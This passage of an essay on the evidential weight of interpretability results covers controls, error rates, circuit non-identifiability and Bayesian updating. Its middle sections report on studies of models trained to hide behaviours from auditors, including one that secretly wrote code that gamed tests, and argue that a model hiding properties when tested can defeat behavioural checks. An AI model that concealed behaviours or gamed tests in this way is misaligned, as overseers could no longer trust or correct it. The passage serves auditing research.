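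However, "close" in this experiment allowed each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, so the autoencoder could still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the autoencoder explained 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%, and its editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Its accuracy at identifying a concept from a single feature was 0.70, the same as the ordinary autoencoder's. Single-feature accuracy is therefore the weakest evidence, of these measures, that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

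### What each control rules out

A null model rules out only the rival explanations it reproduces. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several controls, each of which addresses a different rival explanation. Most of them don't require training the network again.

| Control | What stays the same | Rival it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | Architecture and inputs | The architecture and inputs produce the result without any learning |
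| Random layers with trained embeddings | Also the embeddings | The embeddings already contain the information |
| One reinitialised block of layers | All other weights | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would give the same result |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The method can find a pattern for any labels |
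| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture, inputs and early learning | The result appears before the network learns the behaviour |

Choosing the wrong control can make a test useless. A rotation, for example, changes what each neuron represents but keeps everything a linear probe can read. It is therefore a poor control for the claim that a layer contains some information, but a good one for the claim that a particular neuron represents it. Similarly, a probe that beats shuffled labels has found a real relationship between activations and labels, but a probe on the random BERT would pass that test too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes null baselines as a standard guideline for auditing interpretability studies. Auditors should also check that the baseline matches the claim.

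Most of these controls remove learning from some or all of the network. For an interchange intervention, the bigger worry is often that a trained network gives the predicted answer through a different mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates this situation by planting extra pathways in GPT-2 and other models. It then tries to detect which interventions produced the predicted answer only because of a planted pathway.

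A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a right-mechanism one, so guessing scores 0.5. One obvious detector checks whether the patched activations lie unusually far from normal ones. On one GPT-2 task it scored 0.38 and 0.40 for two kinds of pathway, so the misleading successes tended to lie closer to normal activations than the genuine ones did. The best detectors, which also followed the patch's effects into later parts of the network, scored 0.83 and 0.87. Checking that a patch looks natural therefore does little to lower the false-alarm rate of an interchange intervention.

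### Measuring what a method misses

To measure power, researchers need networks that contain a known mechanism. They can build such a network by hand, or train an ordinary network to behave in a certain way and see whether a method discovers it.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) measures both error rates for one search, which looks for kinds of question on which a language model makes unusually many mistakes. The search concerns the model's behaviour, not its internals, but the procedure would work for either. To count false alarms, the researchers shuffled the mistakes among the questions 50,000 times, which destroys any real pattern. On the LongBench v2 benchmark, the search still reported at least one pattern in 22.6% of shuffles with 100 decoys (meaningless labels that help to calibrate it) and in 9.8% with 1,000. Checking each pattern on held-out questions lowered these rates to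 8.4% and 3.7%.

They then simulated a kind of question that did cause more mistakes. On LongBench, the error rate on those questions had to be 46 or 47 percentage points higher than on the rest for the search to confirm the pattern in about 80% of simulations. Sizeable weaknesses may therefore exist even if such a search confirms nothing.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured power on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator then made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each of several tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

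The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which gave the model many varied texts to continue. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour and trained the models not to confess it. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour and had weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training. Tools that read or altered activations helped somewhat with the first group, but on average they reduced success with the second.

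These rates depend on the investigator as well as the tools. One model secretly wrote code that gave the expected answers to tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue. The investigator also had to make ten guesses about every model, and would have had to even if a model had nothing to hide, so the 58% success rate measures how often it found hidden behaviour that was there, with no matching rate for false alarms.

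Sparse autoencoders may be particularly poor at finding rare features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The features each one recovered were mostly the most common ones. If a method has a power of 0.08 and never gives false alarms, failing to find a feature multiplies the odds that it exists by 0.92, so the odds barely change. A mechanism that operates only in unusual situations would be even harder to find.

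### What finding nothing shows

Suppose a researcher searches a network for a hidden mechanism that has a prior probability of 0.10. The search has a power of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 (all three figures are invented). Of 1,000 such networks, 100 have the mechanism, and the search misses it in 40 of them. The search also finds nothing in 855 of the 900 networks without the mechanism. It therefore finds nothing in 895 networks, 40 of which have the mechanism, so finding nothing lowers the credence from 0.10 to 40/895, or about 0.045.

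The search has roughly halved the credence. A second search might not halve it again, because it could miss the same networks. The table shows how the result changes with the power of the search when the prior and false-alarm rate stay the same. The first two values are close to the lowest and highest group averages in *AuditBench*.

| Power | Credence after finding nothing | Credence after finding something |
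|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.084 | 0.33 |
| 0.51 | 0.054 | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.69 |

Increasing the power from 0.60 to 0.99 makes a clean search almost 40 times as reassuring but barely strengthens a positive report. To make positive reports more convincing, the researcher would have to reduce the false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 and a power of 0.60, a positive report would raise the credence to 0.87.

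For some hypotheses, a behavioural search might have power no higher than its false-alarm rate. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a property whenever someone tests it leaves the same record as a model that never had the property. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1.

This argument is sound for a model that hides perfectly, but concealment can be imperfect. The models in *AuditBench* were trained not to confess, yet the most successful tools there used only the models' text. For anyone who thinks concealment may be imperfect, a clean behavioural test is therefore weak evidence of absence rather than no evidence.

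Internal evidence can be much stronger. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With a prior of 0.10, a power of 0.95 and that false-alarm rate, a clean result would lower the credence to about 0.006. However, these rates apply only to whether a single response was deceptive, in the situations the study tested. A clean result doesn't support the claim that the model has no hidden objective, because a probe can't detect deception that would occur only in a situation that never came up in testing.

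### Whether measured error rates carry over

All of these rates come from small, artificial or specially trained systems, while the networks people most want to understand are large and learned their mechanisms in ordinary training. One argument for relying on the rates anyway is that planted mechanisms should be easier to find. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of the ten facts they were given. An AI investigator had to predict further decisions from ten example decisions and the output of one interpretability tool.

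When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based tools improved these predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into words, did not reliably improve them. Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that struggles in such a simple setting is unlikely to work in a harder one.

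The argument fails if planting a mechanism makes it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training in *Pando* had damaged the models' general abilities and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens failed partly because the models were damaged. If so, tests on damaged models would underestimate its power on undamaged ones.

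Planting can also make a mechanism too easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They used activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations. The oracles' descriptions revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but this fell to 16.3% when other models learned the quirks by imitating the first ones. Mixing the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training, a more realistic method, also tended to produce models that were hard to interpret.

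These two studies seem to disagree about whether realistic models are easier or harder to read, but much of their evidence comes from different tools. When Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of the Italian-food, cake-baking and submarine models from the second study, the logit lens again worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities. The low scores for realistic training came mainly from activation oracles and from steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and observing the effect. So testing on a planted mechanism may make one tool look more powerful than it is and another less.

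*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that interpretability errors carry over from small networks with known mechanisms to pretrained language models. Researchers often score a proposed circuit by replacing all signals from outside it and checking how closely its output matches the full network's. The study compared pairs of circuits of equal size and counted how often this score favoured the one that reproduced the network's answers less well on new prompts. It covered ten tasks in the small networks and four in the language models.

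| Replacement signals | Wrong preference, known mechanisms | Wrong preference, pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 0.7–16.3% | 4.4–7.8% |
| Zeros | 8.4–70.2% | 18.6–53.4% |

The failure occurred in both kinds of network, and using zeros made it more common in all fourteen tasks. A researcher who had studied only the artificial networks would have correctly concluded that zeros are the worse choice, but the failure rate on any one artificial task would have been a poor estimate of the rate in a particular language model. People had also already worked out the circuits for the four language-model tasks, so those tasks may be easier than most.

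Some methods rely on assumptions that hold in artificial networks by design. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tests its method on planted interactions between components, and on networks that a program called Tracr builds from a known algorithm. The first test assumes that interactions are few and that the researcher's list of possible pairs includes the right ones. In the second, Tracr supplies labels that ordinary networks lack. If natural mechanisms break these assumptions, the method could have high power in both tests and much lower power elsewhere.

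The measurements are still worth using, since the alternative is to guess. But comparisons between methods seem to carry over better than exact rates, so a researcher should treat a measured rate as uncertain and average over the values it might have. In the search with a prior of 0.10, suppose the power is equally likely to be 0.6, as measured, or only 0.1. The average chance of a miss is then 0.65, and finding nothing lowers the credence to about 0.07 instead of 0.045.

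When a report is positive, a small doubt about the false-alarm rate can matter more than the measured rate. With a power of 0.6 and a measured false-alarm rate of 0.01, a positive report multiplies the odds by 60. If there is a 10% chance that the real rate on a large model is 0.5, the average rate is about 0.06, and the same report multiplies the odds by only about 10. Repeating the measurement on more toy networks wouldn't remove that doubt, but running controls on models closer to the target model could.

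## When several explanations fit the same results

Error rates help a researcher decide whether a network has a certain mechanism. Deciding which of several mechanisms it has is often harder, because incompatible explanations may all pass the same test. Such explanations are non-identifiable when they fit all the evidence of a given kind equally well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the idea formally. A researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network (such as what it outputs when a certain neuron is zero), a set of candidate explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. Each candidate e then has an average error:

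L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. If several tie, new kinds of question may distinguish them. As long as some candidate correctly predicts every answer, adding a question cannot enlarge the set of perfect candidates.

Several explanations can fit the same results for two main reasons. The first is underspecification, where the researcher allows so many candidate explanations that several fit through flexibility alone. For example, very different probes may predict the same labels equally well. Allowing fewer candidates reduces this problem. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. In that case, researchers need more informative interventions.

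### Every explanation of a small network

In very small networks, researchers can test every candidate explanation and count how many fit the results equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute simple logic functions. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each explanation specified which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network uses and which neurons compute them.

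Interpretability researchers usually follow one of two strategies, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". In the first, they find a circuit and then work out what its parts do. In the second, they propose an algorithm and then search the network for a place where it could run.

To test where-then-what, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned logic gates to each circuit's neurons in every way consistent with the activations, which gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. A researcher who was sure that one of these was right, and had no other reason to prefer any of them, should give each a credence of about 0.00002.

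To test what-then-where, they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score didn't show which algorithm the network used or where. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the point about location more generally, saying that exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions doesn't necessarily determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

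As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that fit equally well rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so interchange interventions can be tested on only 16 pairs of inputs, and many explanations tend to pass when there are so few tests. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations per function in networks trained to compute several functions at once, at least up to four functions, and language models compute far more than four.

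Some of the competing explanations also differ only in their labels. In one XOR network, two of the successful algorithms use the same two neurons, but one of those neurons means "both inputs are 1" in one algorithm and "not both inputs are 1" in the other. These look like two descriptions of one computation. But in the same network, either of two neurons could hold the step "at least one input is 1", and a researcher who wanted to disable that step would need to know which neuron to remove, or whether to remove both.

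### Mappings that fit any network

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher needs a mapping between the steps of the algorithm and the network's activations. A step's value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train the mapping. The trained mapping converts the activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps the values of some coordinates between two inputs, then uses the inverse mapping to convert the result back into activations. In causal abstraction, the theory behind this method, a network implements an algorithm if some allowed mapping makes the two respond in the same way to matching interventions.

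If every invertible mapping is allowed, this condition rules out almost nothing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at each layer, every possible output can be produced by some activation. A sufficiently complicated mapping can act like a lookup table, which recognises each input from its activations and converts every swap into activations that give the required output.

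Their experiments show that training can find such mappings, even for networks that can't do the task. On a task of judging whether pairs of items match, over 80% of interchange interventions on an untrained network gave the output the algorithm predicted. On the two-name task, the figure was close to 100% for untrained Pythia models.

A mapping this flexible greatly weakens the evidence from a successful intervention. In the earlier invented example, a successful interchange intervention on three heads raised a credence from 0.37 to 0.82, assuming a false hypothesis would pass with probability 0.1. If a flexible mapping raised that probability to 0.5, the same result would raise the credence only to 0.48.

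One check is to test the mapping on material it wasn't trained on. Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. It did poorly, which suggests that it had memorised the names. Another option is to allow only linear mappings. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the success of linear mappings rose during training along with the model's own accuracy, while the most flexible mappings were nearly perfect from the start.

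A linear mapping will miss a step that the network represents non-linearly. Small recurrent networks sometimes use non-linear representations, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model using one as a variable in an algorithm. So it is reasonable, though unproven, to assume that linear mappings are enough for language models.

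Linear mappings can also connect features that the network keeps separate. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a grammatical rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1b doesn't follow this rule, but they found a linear mapping under which swapping the supposed gender feature changed the model's preferred verb as the rule predicts. The mapping had joined two separate directions in the model's activations, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls the number of the verb.

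A more plausible hypothesis passed in the same way. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one to the tens column, and Llama 3.1 8B might do something similar. If so, swapping in the supposed "carry" feature from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear mapping reliably produced changes like this. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions the mapping used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Self-repair could explain the small drop. However, the researchers could also train mappings that connected the carry direction to changes other than ten, which suggests that the link to ten came from the mapping.

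### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a simple network to show how explanations can fit the same results equally well and how to decide between them. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. So Y always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

The three serious candidates for the circuit are {A}, {B} and {A, B}. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and checks whether the output Y still equals X. All three candidates pass. The empty circuit fails because its output is always 0.

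Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct answer, {A, B}, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No rule that treats the nodes alike can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Setting one node at a time does separate the candidates. Suppose X is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0. If {A} were the whole circuit, the output would be 0, but the network outputs 1 because B is still 1. Next, suppose X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1. If {B} were the whole circuit, the output would be 0, but the network again outputs 1. Only {A, B} predicts both results.

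The calculation below uses invented priors for a researcher who favours small circuits and is sure that one of the three is right.

| Evidence | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| All three circuits pass the ablation test | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| With X = 1 and A set to 0, the output is 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| With X = 0 and A set to 1, the output is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

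The ablation test shouldn't change the researcher's beliefs about which of the three circuits is right, because all three predict its result with certainty. The researcher's preference for small circuits comes entirely from what they believed before the test. A paper could accurately report that "the circuit {A} reproduces the behaviour perfectly", but readers would be wrong to become more confident in {A} over {B} or {A, B} because of it.

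The first intervention eliminates {A}, and the other two circuits share its credence in proportion to their priors, which gives {B} 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82 and {A, B} 0.10 / 0.55 = 0.18. The researcher has reasoned correctly but is now fairly confident in {B}, which is false. The result didn't distinguish {B} from {A, B}, so the prior still ranks {B} higher, at 4.5 to 1. The second intervention reverses that ranking.

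Real experiments sometimes go wrong. If each intervention has a 2% chance of giving the opposite of what a circuit predicts, {A, B} ends with a probability of about 0.84 and the other two with about 0.08 each.

This network is easy to explain because the researcher already knows which nodes to set. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs, and finding interventions that reveal such pathways is an open problem. Barez and colleagues note that researchers who have identified one pathway often can't tell whether it is enough to produce the behaviour or is one of several that produce it together.

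### Competing circuits in language models

Ties also occur in pretrained language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the two-name task, with a penalty for reusing connections from circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each got every answer right on its own. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two combined. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

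Part of this variety comes from lenient tests. Chen and colleagues set all the connections outside these circuits to zero, the kind of replacement that Geng and colleagues found more likely to favour the wrong circuit. When they ran ACDC several times and varied only the order in which it considered the heads, the circuits shared 4% of their connections when the replacement values were zeros and 29% when they were activations from other prompts. With another search method, the circuits shared 5% when they only had to get the right name and 29% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of this extra overlap is connections that affect the rest of the output but don't matter to the task. The circuits still varied a good deal under the stricter tests.

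Overdetermination can also appear within a small group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a run on the first step alone often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "France", to the final answer, "Paris".

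Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Across three small models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this difference is tentative. Still, showing that a group of neurons changes an answer is poor evidence that the behaviour depends on that particular group.

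Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model continues a repeated sequence. Some circuits came from prompts made of common words and others from prompts made of rare ones. The circuits had different connections, as if the models handled rare words differently from common ones.

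But the connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Activations from common-word and rare-word prompts were also interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. They conclude that a circuit search picks one of many equivalent circuits, and that small differences in the prompts affect which one.

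*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for variants of a single task. Circuits from different variants reproduced the model's behaviour on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. These results can both be right, because the computation may depend on the form of the task but not on how common the words are.

Together, the two studies suggest that if two circuits have different connections but each works on the other's prompts, the difference is only weak evidence of two mechanisms. The evidence is much stronger if neither circuit works on the other's prompts.

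### What to believe when explanations tie

The most direct way to choose between explanations that fit the same results is to look for an experiment for which they predict different outcomes, as Hu and colleagues recommend. In the two-pathway network, two settings of a single node were enough to distinguish the explanations. But this takes more work as the number of candidates grows. Even when an explanation passes a demanding test, rivals may pass it too, as many did when Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions.

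Researchers can also narrow the candidate explanations, for example by allowing only linear mappings or only the smallest circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting such restrictions as assumptions, because excluding an explanation doesn't show that it fits the results any worse than the ones that remain. Whether simplicity justifies excluding explanations is a separate question. In Méloux and colleagues' networks, simplicity wasn't enough to single out one explanation.

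If a tie remains, the paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations. For the two-pathway network after the ablation test, a researcher would report that either pathway is enough and that the data don't show which ones the network uses. The credence in a claim shared by several surviving explanations is the sum of their credences, so it can be higher than the credence in any one of them. With the invented priors, no circuit has a credence above 0.45, but the claim that A takes part has 0.55, and the claim that at least one of A and B takes part has 1. Similarly, a researcher who has found 20 different circuits for a task can be more confident about a core that the circuits share than about any one circuit.

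Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about whether it is a problem when several explanations fit equally well. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is a useful summary of a network, and several can be good at once if they help people predict and control it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position, arguing that explanations are correct only relative to a purpose, but that which one is best is objective once researchers have fixed the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error.

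Pragmatists still have to break some ties. All three circuits in the two-pathway network are equally useful for predicting its normal output. But someone who relied on {A} to switch the output off would remove A, and the output would stay on. Usefulness for one purpose is weak evidence of usefulness for another, so a pragmatist should assign credence to a claim like "this circuit predicts what happens when we remove parts of it", and base it on tests of that claim.

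Realists hold that a network runs a particular algorithm, which researchers can discover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, hold that each network has a unique underlying explanation. A realist can reply that ties between explanations show the limits of the tests, not the absence of a fact about how the network works. The two-pathway network does use both pathways, and better interventions established this. {A} and {B} seemed to be rivals only because each was presented as the whole mechanism. The weaker claims that A is enough and that B is enough are both true.

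Chen and colleagues conclude that mechanistic explanations of language models are inherently non-canonical, so no single circuit should be called the mechanism for a task. They propose instead that a dense collection of partly redundant pathways produces the behaviour. Although their conclusion sounds hostile to realism, a realist could accept this proposal as the true account, because it is a claim about what is in the network. The copying results of Makou and colleagues also fit realism, provided that the realist looks for a shared computation rather than a unique list of connections.

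Realism is harder to defend when two explanations agree on every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make the same predictions. No evidence could change the odds between two such explanations. A realist would have to say either that one is true although nobody can find out which, or that they are the same explanation in different words. The second answer is plausible for the XOR algorithms that differ only in their labels.

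If an experiment could distinguish between explanations that fit the same results, realists and pragmatists should update in the same way, and neither should be confident in any one explanation until someone runs the experiment. They differ about when to stop looking. If the remaining explanations make the same predictions for every use anyone has in mind, a pragmatist has no reason to continue, but a realist still doesn't know which one is true.

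## Whether the best explanation deserves extra credence

When two accounts of a network fit every result equally well, one may still explain the results better, and many people would find it more believable for that reason. Philosophers call this reasoning inference to the best explanation. Gilbert Harman, who gave it that name, wrote in 1965 that one may infer a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would, as Cabrera (2017) recounts in *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?*

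*Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism* (Douven and Schupbach, 2015) gives an example from 1667, when a Dutch fleet attacked the English and people in Cambridge could hear the guns. Isaac Newton noticed that the sound was getting louder and concluded that the Dutch had won. Other explanations would have fitted the noise, such as the English winning and then mutinying and attacking their own headquarters, but a Dutch victory was the best one.

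Harman's rule is about what to believe, not how strongly to believe it. Philosophers disagree about how it relates to Bayes' rule, and there are three main views:

- **A rival to Bayes' rule.** The best explanation deserves more credence than Bayes' rule gives it.
- **A way of applying Bayes' rule.** The quality of an explanation affects its prior or its likelihood, and Bayes' rule does the rest.
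- **A rule for full belief.** Bayes' rule sets the credences, and the quality of an explanation helps to settle whether someone may simply believe it.

### The bonus rule

Bas van Fraassen sketched the rival rule in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) in order to criticise it. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, defends it. Where Bayes' rule multiplies priors by likelihoods and rescales the products to add up to 1, the bonus rule adds something for explanatory quality before rescaling. If exactly one of the hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ is true, then after evidence E:

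new credence in Hᵢ = [P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) + f(Hᵢ, E)] / Σⱼ [P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ) + f(Hⱼ, E)]

In Douven's version, f is a fixed bonus c for the best explanation and zero for the others, and hypotheses that tie for best share the bonus. If c is zero, this is Bayes' rule.

Suppose H₁ and H₂ each have a prior of 0.5, and a result E has probability 0.6 under H₁ and 0.4 under H₂. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.30 and 0.20, so Bayes' rule gives H₁ a credence of 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If H₁ is the better explanation and we add a bonus of 0.1 to its product for that, its credence rises to 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67.

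People seem to give extra credence to hypotheses that explain the evidence well. Douven and Schupbach analysed an experiment in which 26 people watched ten balls being drawn from one of two urns without knowing which. The first urn held 30 black balls and 10 white, and the second held 15 black and 25 white. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and estimated the probability that it was the first urn. The correct probabilities accounted for 83% of the variation in these estimates, and adding the participants' ratings of the explanations raised this to 90%. Researchers may therefore give good explanations extra credence without meaning to, though the experiment doesn't show whether they should.

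### The Dutch book argument

Van Fraassen objected that people who follow the bonus rule will accept a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. He learned the argument from David Lewis, who presented it in a seminar at Princeton in the 1970s. It has four premises:

1. Credences commit people to bets. Someone whose credence in a claim is 0.6 should pay anything up to 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and should sell such a bet for anything more.
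2. If someone plans to update by a rule other than Bayes' rule, a bookmaker who knows the plan can offer bets that they should accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Lewis proved this as a theorem.
3. A plan that allows a guaranteed loss is irrational.
4. If a plan is irrational as a guide to betting, it is also irrational as a way to form beliefs.

In the example with H₁ and H₂, a researcher who uses the bonus rule thinks before the experiment that H₁ has a probability of 0.60 if E occurs. The researcher therefore considers 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if H₁ is true, with a refund if E doesn't occur. A bookmaker buys this bet from the researcher. If E then occurs, the researcher's credence in H₁ rises to 0.667, and the bookmaker sells the bet back for 66.7 cents. The two bets cancel out, and the researcher has lost 6.7 cents.

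So far, the researcher loses only if E occurs. To guarantee a loss, the bookmaker adds a side bet before the experiment, in which the researcher wins 3.3 cents if E occurs and loses 3.3 cents if it doesn't. This bet is fair too, because the researcher's credence in E is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The table shows the researcher's gains and losses in cents, rounded.

| Bet | E occurs, H₁ true | E occurs, H₂ true | E doesn't occur |
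|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the refundable bet on H₁ for 60 | −40 | +60 | 0 |
| Buys a bet on H₁ for 66.7 after E | +33.3 | −66.7 | – |
| Side bet on E | +3.3 | +3.3 | −3.3 |
| Total | −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |

The researcher loses about 3.3 cents for every dollar staked. All three bets are exactly fair by the researcher's credences at the time, so the bookmaker could make each one slightly attractive and still profit.

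### Objections to the premises

Some philosophers deny that people have to judge each bet separately as it is offered. Douven cites work in which people consider later bets before deciding on earlier ones, and some who break Bayes' rule can then avoid the loss. He therefore doubts that the theorem in the second premise is as secure as it sounds. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, answers a similar suggestion about a related argument. He points out that people's own credences can make the last bet worth taking even when they remember all the earlier ones. The same is true here. If E has occurred and the researcher refuses the last bet, the earlier bets lose 36.7 cents if H₁ is true and win 63.3 cents if H₂ is true. With a credence of two-thirds in H₁, that is an average loss of 3.3 cents, so any discount on the last bet makes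 it worth taking. Refusing the earlier bets would help only if the bookmaker then withheld the last one.

Another way to avoid exploitation may be to change the prior, because Lewis's theorem concerns a prior and an updating rule together. Pettigrew describes Douven's proposal to keep the credences that the bonus rule recommends but reach them by Bayes' rule from a different prior. In the example, the researcher could start by assigning E a probability of 0.67 if H₁ is true and 0.33 if H₂ is true, instead of 0.6 and 0.4. Bayes' rule would then give a credence of 0.67 in H₁, and no bookmaker could exploit the change.

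Pettigrew replies that this conflicts with the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances. If the chance of E under H₁ is 0.6, the researcher can't also assign E a probability of 0.67 given H₁. Switching to the new prior without new evidence would also expose the researcher to a guaranteed loss. The reply is strong when the likelihoods are known, as with coins and urns. When they are only estimates, a researcher may have good reason to revise them, but doing so is an ordinary part of applying Bayes' rule.

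Douven mainly objects to the third premise. Eating at a restaurant also costs money people could foreseeably have saved by cooking, but it isn't irrational if the meal is worth the price. The bonus rule might likewise have benefits that outweigh the losses it risks, especially as few people ever meet such a bookmaker. Pettigrew agrees that exposure to a guaranteed loss doesn't by itself make credences irrational.

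Many Bayesians gave up the argument because of the fourth premise. They came to think that losing bets shows a practical fault, whereas the question is what the evidence justifies people in believing. Douven thinks they conceded too much, since people's practical interests may affect what they are justified in believing. Both sides moved on to other arguments about whether breaking Bayes' rule leads to worse decisions or less accurate beliefs.

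### Better decisions and more accurate credences

Pettigrew's practical argument uses a theorem that Peter Brown published in 1976. Suppose someone is about to learn the result of an experiment and will then choose whichever option has the highest expected value. By their present credences, no updating rule will lead to better choices on average than Bayes' rule.

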